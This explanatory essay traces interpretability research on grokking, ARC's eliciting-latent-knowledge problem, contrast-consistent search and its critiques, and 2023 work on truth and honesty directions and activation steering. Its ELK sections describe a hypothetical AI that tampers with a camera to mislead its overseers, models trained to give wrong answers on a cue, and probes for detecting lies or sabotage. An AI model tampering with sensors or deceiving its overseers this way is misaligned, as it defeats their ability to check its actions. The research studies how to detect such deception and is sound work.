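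The tests that alter the network are stronger evidence. When the team removed every wave from the output scores except those in the formula, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed waves had been slightly increasing it. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity gave a loss of 5.27, worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

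Nanda could not explain why the embedding stored a sixth frequency that the neurons didn't use, or why one group of neurons was active on every input. The other five frequencies are arbitrary, since a network trained from different random weights learns a different set.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda told AXRP that he had worked hard to understand the finished network, and that an explanation of what happened during training then "just fell out". Once the team knew the five frequencies, they could measure how far each saved copy of the network had progressed. They called these measurements progress measures, and two of them matter most.

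Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores. If it falls, the wave-based method is getting better. Excluded loss, which the team measured on the training data, is the loss when only those frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has only memorised its examples, but one that relies on the waves should get much worse.

Training then divides into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorises, and the five frequencies play no part. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, accuracy on unseen pairs looks flat, but the excluded loss climbs and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is gradually switching from memorised answers to the wave-based method. From 9,400 to 14,000, with the method that generalises already built, weight decay removes the memorised answers, which the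 network no longer needs, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply.

This rules out an early idea from Beren Millidge, later a co-author of Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders. In January 2022 he suggested that a network which has fitted its data moves at random among equally good solutions until it reaches one that generalises. A random walk wouldn't show steady progress for 8,000 epochs before generalising.

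The measures are of limited use as an early warning because they depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. The team acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work on one small network.

### Why a network switches at all

*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues at MIT, appeared in May 2022, about three months before Nanda and Lieberum's paper, and approached the puzzle from physics. It studied a simplified network that adds two embedding vectors and passes the sum to a decoder. Suppose the network has learned from training that 6 + 8 is 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, so that the four embeddings form a parallelogram, the decoder will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

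With enough training examples, the parallelograms force the embeddings to line up in order. For ordinary addition of numbers below 10, the theory predicted a threshold of about 40% of the pairs, which matched experiments. In a real transformer learning modular addition, the embeddings formed a circle at about the time the model generalised. The team also concluded that grokking results from badly chosen training settings. With a high rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the delay disappeared.

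Nanda and Lieberum explained the switch by simplicity. Memorising takes more weight for each extra example, while a general method takes the same weight however many examples there are. Above some amount of data, the general method therefore needs less weight, and weight decay favours it. They could produce grokking on other tasks by setting the amount of data just above the crossover. For five-digit addition, Nanda found this amount by hand, at about 700 examples out of about ten billion possible sums. They labelled this part of the post as speculative.

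A year later, in September 2023, Vikrant Varma and four colleagues at Google DeepMind developed much the same idea into a theory that made new predictions, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They called a circuit efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with a small total size of weights. If the general circuit is more efficient only above a critical amount of data, then a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize when it continues training on less. They tested this prediction, confirmed it, and named the effect "ungrokking". They also predicted and observed that networks trained on close to the critical amount jumped late but only to middling accuracy. These results support the theory better than fitting the original jump would, because nobody had seen the effects beforehand.

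Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov, a physicist at Meta AI and the University of Maryland, trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent without regularisation, and it still grokked. Regularisation only made grokking happen sooner and with less data. The weights in his network began to grow when grokking started, whereas those in Nanda's shrank sharply. Nanda's networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation. The two set-ups differ in architecture and loss function, so both findings can be right, but in that case "cleanup" describes grokking in only one kind of network.

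Other researchers found grokking well beyond modular addition. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no layers in which a circuit could form. They suggested that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution balances complexity against error. That supports the general idea of a trade-off more than any particular explanation based on circuits. The cause of grokking was still an open question in September 2026, when *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) proposed a further theory based on weight decay.

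### Writing the weights down

Gromov also wrote down the weights of a network that performs modular addition, without training it. Nobody had done this for Nanda's transformer.

His hidden neurons add two cosines and square the result. Squaring is a cheap way to multiply, because $(u+v)^2$ contains the product $2uv$. Neuron $k$ computes

$$\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n + \varphi_1\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m + \varphi_2\right)\right)^2$$

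where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers to add, $p$ is the modulus and the $\varphi$s shift the waves. Expanding the square gives a wave in $n+m$, which is what the network needs, along with waves in $2n$, $2m$ and $n-m$, which it doesn't. The output weights are cosines with a shift of their own, $\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$ for every neuron, and the shifts are otherwise random, the useful waves line up and the rest nearly cancel. More neurons give better cancellation, so the accuracy rises with width.

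Gromov then trained the same architecture and found periodic weights that nearly satisfied this rule. His formula extends to sums such as $n^2 + m^2$. The network could also learn modular multiplication, but he had no formula for that. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the solution to sums of many terms and found similar weights in trained networks.

Depen Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 why cosines should appear. The theorem, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, covers two-layer networks that square their inputs and have at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. Any such network with the largest possible margin between the right answer and the wrong ones must consist of single-frequency cosines that follow Gromov's rule, and must use every frequency. Nanda's transformer used only five of 56, so the theorem explains why it used cosines but not why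 it used so few frequencies.

### Other ways to add on a circle

In June 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas showed, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that some networks with circular embeddings don't use Nanda's algorithm. They called his method the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network skips the multiplication and simply adds the two points on the circle:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\left(w(a+b)/2\right)\\ \sin\left(w(a+b)/2\right)\end{pmatrix}$$

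The vector sum of the two points lies on a line through the centre that depends only on $a+b$. Modulo 7, both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 equal 2. The first pair gives a point at 231.4° and the second a point at 51.4°, on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line. The later layers compute which line, or slice, the point is on.

The pizza method has a weakness that the clock lacks. When $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero, so the point lands near the centre and the signal is weak. For 3 + 6 the point is 0.45 from the centre, compared with 2 for 1 + 1. The network needs other frequencies to cover such pairs. A pizza network's confidence therefore depends on $a-b$, which gives a way to tell the two methods apart.

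Zhong's team trained transformers whose attention ranged from fixed and uniform to fully learned. Models with nearly uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Some models ran several imperfect methods side by side. A picture of a circle is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. An earlier form of the pizza idea appears in the revised version of the MIT paper, where Liu and colleagues remarked that their decoder treated all points within a "pizza slice" as nearly the same.

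Researchers disagree about whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really different. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining rough information from several frequencies. Researchers agree that the networks use waves, but they can describe the same weights at several levels of detail and count the algorithms differently at each.

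A second dispute concerns operations other than modular addition. The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which are combined by doing one rearrangement after another. In February 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn all group operations in the same way. In their account, a network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two elements being combined, and scores each candidate answer by how close the product is to that candidate's matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes the familiar cosine.

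In December 2023 Dashiell Stander and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, found a different method in networks trained on S5 and S6. These networks sorted the elements into cosets, equal-sized blocks that divide up a group much as odd and even divide up the whole numbers. Knowing which block contains the answer in several different divisions is enough to identify it. Power and colleagues at OpenAI had already noted that each cluster in their plot of a network trained on S5 was a coset.

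In October 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tested whether either account could be used to prove how accurate a network is. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should yield a guarantee of the network's accuracy with less computation than checking every input. Neither account gave a useful guarantee. A fuller explanation that drew on both guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks they trained. Chughtai's and Stander's teams had each supported their accounts with evidence from weights and ablations, the same kinds of evidence that Nanda's team used. Such evidence can therefore favour two incompatible explanations of similar networks, at least when the task is more complicated than addition.

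### Addition in large language models

Periodic representations also appear in large language models, which learn addition from ordinary text rather than from problems modulo 113. Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in February 2025 that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles whose periods include 10 and 100. They argued that the models add by manipulating this helix with a version of the clock algorithm.

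In October 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found many neurons rather than a single algorithm. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a sum within a certain range, and together they make the right answer most likely.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published alongside its circuit-tracing work in March 2025, fits somewhere between the two. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit, which is addition modulo 10, along another. But the features involved looked more like a lookup table for digits than like trigonometry, and the study may have missed steps because it relied on a replacement model.

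### Whether the labs were trying, and what the work took

No lab seems to have published an attempt to reverse-engineer a grokked network before August 2022. OpenAI had released the code, and its team, which had drawn the circle, said its next step would be to test whether certain measures of the shape of the loss around a solution predict how well it generalises. Finding the mechanism inside one network would not have answered that question. At Apple, Vimal Thilak and colleagues studied the role of the training algorithm in 2022. Researchers at companies were interested in grokking, but they were mostly asking when and why it happens, and hardly anyone was asking what the network computes.

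This work needed little computing power. Power and colleagues said that such experiments run quickly on a single graphics card, and the MIT team ran all of its experiments on two cards within a few days. Nanda did his analysis in a notebook that anyone could open in a browser.

The work took skill and free time. In the blog post *Interlude*, Nanda wrote that he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and was taking time off. He and Lieberum wrote that the true reason for the project was that Nanda was on holiday and got "extremely nerd-sniped", meaning he couldn't leave a good puzzle alone, and that its relevance to alignment was an afterthought. A grant programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported the work. Lieberum had reproduced grokking in a one-layer model and noticed that its activations were strongly periodic, and Nanda worked out the rest.

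Nanda later thought he had picked the problem semi-accidentally and that it suited him well. Machine learning researchers cared about grokking for their own reasons, and the small network and clean task made the model unusually easy to analyze. He thought the result was valuable mainly because it showed that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and that people paid too much attention to the algorithm itself.

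### Three comparisons

The MIT paper is the closest in time, about three months before the post. Both groups found that a circle appears in the embeddings when the network generalises, which OpenAI's plot had already suggested. But the MIT team didn't explain how a transformer gets from two points on a circle to an answer, and that explanation was the central claim of Nanda and Lieberum's post. On Patinkin's rule, the two results match only in part. The two groups were in touch by August. Nanda and Lieberum thank Eric Michaud, one of the MIT authors, and the MIT team's revised paper cites the post.

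Gromov's result is the closest match in substance, since his cosines do the same job as Nanda's. His paper appeared nearly five months after the post and a few days before the longer paper by Nanda's team, which went up on 12 January 2023. He discussed the post in his introduction. His physicist's derivation owes little to the post's methods, and he may have had the formula before he read it, but he didn't say whether he did, so independence remains unproven. He is also the only person from a lab on this side of the comparison, and he was partly an academic.

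Google DeepMind's account does not count as independent. Four of its five authors, Varma, Rohin Shah, Zachary Kenton and János Kramár, are thanked for discussions in the August 2022 post, which already contained the argument about a crossover. Shah may also have influenced the post, because he had published a conjecture about grokking in his newsletter in 2021. DeepMind added a definition and two confirmed predictions.

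On the published record, the phenomenon and the algorithm were each discovered once, and the explanation of the switch was a single idea that improved as it passed from outsiders to a lab. However, Nanda mentioned in a footnote that a friend had come up with the algorithm independently while exploring grokking. He gave no name or date, so nobody can check how far apart the two discoveries were, but the remark gives some reason to doubt that the algorithm would have gone undiscovered for long once OpenAI had published the puzzle.

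"Outside the labs" also needs qualifying, because Nanda's team took its methods from work he had done at Anthropic. In the 2023 paper he thanked the company's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

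## Finding what a model knows without labels: an academic answer to a published problem

On 14 December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group founded by Paul Christiano, published a report on a problem that it wanted other people to work on. OpenAI, by contrast, set outsiders a puzzle by accident when it described grokking. On 7 December 2022, 358 days after ARC's report, four academics posted a method for an easier version of ARC's problem. This case tests whether an answer to a published question can count as parallel discovery.

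### ARC's problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look fine. The predictor must in some sense contain the information that the video is misleading, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to give people this information when they can check its answers only in easy cases. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts the predictor's information into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answers that a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every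 easy case, so training on those cases can't favour the direct translator.

ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Its researchers played a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible AI on which it would fail. A single coherent counterexample defeats the strategy, even if it is unlikely. For instance, ARC's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video.

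### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Haotian Ye of Peking University set the worst case aside. They asked whether one could get answers to yes-no questions out of existing language models using only the activations, with no labels and no reference to what the model says. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

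1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activation vector at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for the "No" vectors.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability that the statement is true.

If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, the loss for one question is

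$$L = \left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term comes from logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The second term penalises hedging. A few pairs show why the method needs both:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
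| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe that always answered 0.5 would make the first term zero, and one that always answered 0 would make the second term zero. The probe's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which for the first row is 0.85, or "Yes". The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes".

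The third step keeps the probe from relying on whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No". Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers. The first is 5 if the statement ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Without step 3, a probe could use only the first number, give every pair probabilities near (1, 0), and reach a loss near zero while answering "Yes" to everything. Subtracting the averages turns the first number into 0 everywhere. The second number is unchanged if half the questions have the answer "Yes", because its average is then 0. If every answer were "Yes", the subtraction would erase the second number too, but Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

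### What the method achieved

They tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, general questions and common sense. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They used 8 to 13 prompt wordings per dataset. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, or asking the model directly. They also calibrated that baseline by adjusting the model's threshold until it gave each answer half the time.

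| Method | Average accuracy | Variation across prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The averages leave out one model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the calibrated baseline by 4 points and was about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but it did worse than the baseline on RoBERTa. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that simply generates text from left to right, as today's chatbots do.

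In the more interesting test, the team tried to make models give false answers by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the calibrated accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. That looks like a gap between the model's outputs and what it represents. According to a footnote, however, correct answers in the prefix had much the same effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's answers without making it imitate the errors.

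The evaluation also slightly favoured CCS. The loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes", so the team scored both labelings on the test set and kept the better one. A probe that was right 30% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate. The team described a way to choose between the two without labels, but did not use it in these results.

### How much of this came from ARC

Burns and his co-authors cite ARC's report as related work. They write that ARC treats a similar problem as a theoretical one about the worst case, whereas they treat theirs as an empirical one on which progress is possible with current models. They thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, who was also at ARC, for discussions of the work's "longer-term impacts", and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early in the project.

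The following week Burns (2022) explained his motives more fully in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He argued that training on human feedback will stop working once systems know much more than people do, because people won't be able to judge their claims. A method that never uses human judgement might work equally well before and after that point. He again called the problem similar to ARC's in many ways, said he was more or less happy with ARC's definition of honesty, and thanked Barnes and Christiano. In an interview a month later he said he worried that theoretical alignment work was often hard to verify and too focused on the worst case.

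None of this shows that the report prompted the project. His acknowledgements suggest that ARC influenced how he understood the purpose of the work more than how he designed the method, but that is an inference from a few words. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous decade, and Burns and colleagues also cite a 2021 DeepMind paper on models that mislead the people who evaluate them.

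Readers connected CCS to ARC's problem more strongly than Burns did. One commenter on his post speculated that CCS became so popular partly because it came out when the problem was still new and exciting.

Replying under the post, Christiano mostly agreed with it. He liked the paper as a test of whether models represent truth in a simple way, which he thought more likely than not, at least until some time after models pass human level. He disagreed about how much it mattered to do without labels. If truth is simple to read from the activations, a probe trained with labels should find it too, so he thought the crucial question was how simple truth is to read. He saw the lack of labels mostly as a way to check a method.

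He also found it unsurprising that CCS could compete with zero-shot prompting, since a model will obviously represent something close to what it is about to say. Burns replied that he had expected to need labels to find even that. Christiano estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe with labels. On the published averages, it closed 40% of the gap measured from the plain baseline, but only 24% measured from the calibrated one. These fractions are hard to interpret, because labels also teach a probe what the task is, so some of the gap may not reflect what the model knows.

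### What else satisfies the loss

CCS can't solve ARC's problem on its own, because a human simulator, a probe that predicts what a person would say, would also minimize its loss. Someone who believes a statement disbelieves its negation, so this probe would give the two confident probabilities that add up to 1, whether or not the person is right.

Burns raised this objection in his post, though not in the paper. He guessed that a very capable model would represent only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could find them all by running the search repeatedly and then work out which one represents the model's own view. Choosing among even 1,024 candidates would take only ten yes-or-no choices. To separate the model's view from a human one, he suggested using questions too hard for any person. The "what a person would say" feature should stay near 50% on those questions, while the model's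 own feature should give confident answers. He credited that idea to Barnes. The test needs a model that can answer questions people can't, so nobody could run it properly at the time.

The objections of 2023 were about current models. On 13 March Fabien Roger posted *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reported that, in models that generate text, CCS depended heavily on the prompt. He also scored untrained, random directions by the CCS paper's lenient rule to see how much of the accuracy came from the rule. In May Scott Emmons argued that the method's accuracy came from the contrast pairs rather than the logic in the loss. His best evidence was a test in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues subtracted each "No" vector from its "Yes" vector and took the direction along which the differences varied most. That method uses no probabilities and no rule about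 negation, and it averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a gender direction in word vectors in much the same way in 2016, from pairs such as "she" and "he".

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* the same year. Some of their results suggest that CCS may track which statement carries the positive label, information that step 3 is supposed to remove.

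On 15 December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and others at Google DeepMind published the most general objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output (1, 0) for questions that have the property and (0, 1) for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe has learned nothing about truth.

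That shows such a probe exists, but it may not be linear. The probe has to give the two statements in a pair opposite scores, and an animal in the question appears in both. A linear probe can therefore work only if the activations also encode some combination of the property and the answer. The team's experiments showed that they sometimes do. In one, the researchers ended each text with either "banana" or "shed" at random, and the probes learned to tell the words apart. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes found her opinion instead of the correct answer. They concluded that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

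Defenders of CCS could accept most of this. A later review of Burns's post agreed that the contrast pairs were responsible for the performance and that CCS doesn't reliably find a single truth direction. The reviewer still thought the headline results would roughly hold up against a fairer baseline, partly because of Roger's tests with random directions. The reviewer also credited Burns with trying something simple that many people, including the reviewer, had expected to fail. Another commenter thought that people had dramatically overrated the experiments but that the ideas in the post had held up.

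*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method. Step 3 removes only the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The repair is to group similar activations first and normalise each group separately.

Burns and colleagues had not tested CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up. Researchers at EleutherAI built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to make systematic errors on 12 datasets whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could still recover the right answer. This is a cleaner demonstration than the misleading prefix, because the researchers knew when and how the model would be wrong. But they had trained the model to make errors on a cue, and the right answer might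 be harder to find in a model that learned to mislead people in some other way. EleutherAI's description of the wider project, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, credits ARC with identifying the problem.

### From probes to training in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Jiaxin Wen, Burns and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, applied the idea of consistency without labels to training. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a set of examples, searching for labels that contradict each other as little as possible and that the model can predict well from one another. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. In judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions, this did about as well as training on correct labels. The method works only if the relevant concept is already prominent in the model, a condition the DeepMind team had found unreliable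 for probes.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 5 March 2026) reports stress tests of CCS, several ways of prompting, and the simpler method based on differences, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two first authors were MATS and Anthropic fellows, and the last author was Roger, by then at Anthropic.

Their first challenge was the one DeepMind had raised. They added features such as flattery, punctuation style or verb tense to mathematics solutions, independently of whether the solutions were correct. The methods performed worse, especially when the added feature was prominent. Natural distractions had the same effect. Given political claims, most methods picked up the claims' political leaning, even though the prompt clearly asked whether they were true.

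The second challenge was unbalanced data. A developer looking for rare sabotage may have a training set in which almost everything is harmless. As the two-number example shows, this could make CCS fail, because step 3 can subtract most of the signal when nearly every answer is the same. A LessWrong forum post of 5 August 2023 had already reported that imbalance harms CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The methods did poorly on a balanced set, partly because of irrelevant features such as answer length, and often did worse when 99% or all of the training examples were safe.

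The third was questions with no correct answer. The methods were often as confident about contested political values as about arithmetic. One method, which repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier answers, ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

Combining several probes, or adding a few easy labeled questions to the CCS loss, sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. These results are only indirect evidence against Wen's method, because the team did not test any method that fine-tunes the model. They used repeated prompting instead because earlier work had found that it often produces similarly accurate labels with far less compute. They also admit that some of their datasets are artificial.

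Their most worrying point, which doesn't depend on the datasets, is that these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and without labels nobody can tell when a method has found the wrong feature.

### Applying the three tests

ARC and the Berkeley team reached different results. ARC mainly claimed that a particular problem is important and hard, while Burns mainly claimed that a particular method works on current models. CCS doesn't meet ARC's standard, because a breaker can defeat it with the human simulator alone. No one can show that the two works were independent, either. They came out 358 days apart, so Burns had time to read ARC's report before he began, and he has described his motives but hasn't said when he started.

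Publishing a question makes an answer more likely and is a shared cause of every attempt to answer it, but it doesn't make the person who asked a co-discoverer. CCS would be a multiple discovery only if a second group had found something like it at around the same time, and none seems to have done so. Because ARC's report had a large and motivated readership for a year, this is weak evidence that CCS would have taken a while to appear without Burns.

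The objections to CCS come closer to a multiple discovery. Between March and December 2023, Roger, Emmons, Levinstein and Herrmann, and the DeepMind team each published reasons to doubt that the method finds truth as such. All were responding to the CCS paper, whose code was public. Their results overlap but aren't identical. Emmons questioned what the loss contributes, while the DeepMind team proved that it can't single out knowledge. The outsiders published first, with Roger's post appearing 277 days before the DeepMind paper. That paper cited both Emmons's work and Levinstein and Herrmann's, so it wasn't independent of them, although the proof may have been.

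Credit for the method has since shifted towards the labs. In a talk about the DeepMind paper *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma introduced CCS as "a piece of work from OpenAI". Burns later worked at OpenAI, but he developed CCS as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

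## Truth and honesty directions in 2023: one discovery or several?

Burns's contrast-consistent search looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. Within about ten months of his paper, four more groups reported reading truth or honesty from activations, and three of them also changed a model's answers by pushing its activations along a direction. Researchers often cite these papers together as evidence that language models have a "truth direction". All four groups worked at universities or non-profits and published within 167 days of one another, but it is not clear that they found the same thing.

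### Classifying statements

On 26 April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell described a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*). They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, inventions and chemical elements, then trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

At the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% on Meta's OPT-6.7B. Giving the same model a few labeled examples and asking it directly yielded only 54%. The classifier reached 83% on Llama-2-7B, but that result must come from the revision of 17 October, because Llama 2 didn't exist in April.

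Despite the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, their experiments involved hardly any lying. The model mostly read sentences the researchers had assembled. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, their classifier's accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they adjusted its threshold. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could succeed even if no single direction encoded truth. The experiments showed that activations contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along a single direction.

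### A direction from four points

The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activation vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. A true statement adds (2, 0) to it and a false one adds (−2, 0). A statement about cities also adds (1, 1), and one about companies adds (−1, −1).

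| Statement | Activation vector | Score along (4, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True, about a company | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False, about a city | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False, about a company | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The two classes have averages (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. On data that a line can separate, logistic regression instead moves a linear probe towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, −1).

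Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but they have different effects when used to change the model. Adding (4, 0) to the false city statement gives (3, 1), the vector of a true city statement. Adding (2, −2), which is along the probe's direction, moves the probe's score by the same amount, from −2 to 2, but turns the false city statement into a true company statement. It also moves the false company statement to (−1, −3), which isn't the vector of any statement in the table.

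### Pushing the activations

Vectors of this kind can change what a model writes on any subject. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a constant and added it to the model's activations on a new prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Alexander Turner was an independent researcher, and his team described the technique on the Alignment Forum on 13 May, before posting the paper on 20 August.

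On 6 June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied a similar method to truthfulness. The team, at Harvard, used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. They then selected 48 of the best heads and shifted the output $x_h$ of each one at every new token:

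$$x_h \rightarrow x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the head's direction, $\sigma_h$ measures how widely its activations vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score includes informativeness because a model could otherwise get full marks by always replying that it had no comment. The gain was smaller on plain LLaMA-7B, and it depended on the direction:

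| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Trained probe | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The four-point example suggests one reason why the difference of means did best. In a separate comparison, however, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, against 43.5% for the intervention. On three other benchmarks, the same vectors raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

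*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Nina Rimsky (now Panickssery) and five colleagues, followed on 9 December. The team averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs of examples, which is less noisy than using a single pair as Turner had, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. Turner was a co-author, so the paper developed his method rather than rediscovering it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a weakness in the method, which adds the same amount however strongly the model already shows the behaviour.

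### Honesty

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), posted on 2 October, made the distinction between truthfulness and honesty central to its experiments on lying. It defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods, and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. A model that repeats a mistake it has learned is therefore honest but not truthful. Most of the paper's 21 authors worked at universities or at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

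To find a direction for honesty, the team took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and instructed the model to be honest or dishonest while it responded. They subtracted the activations within each pair, flipped the sign of every other difference, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most. In the four-point example, pairing statements on the same topic gives (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so this procedure finds the same line as the difference of means, but it doesn't show which end of the line is "true".

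The direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. The team also tested it when the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, though the evidence there consists of a few examples. In one, the detector responded to a phrase about a grade high enough to "raise suspicion", where the model was discussing a lie rather than telling one.

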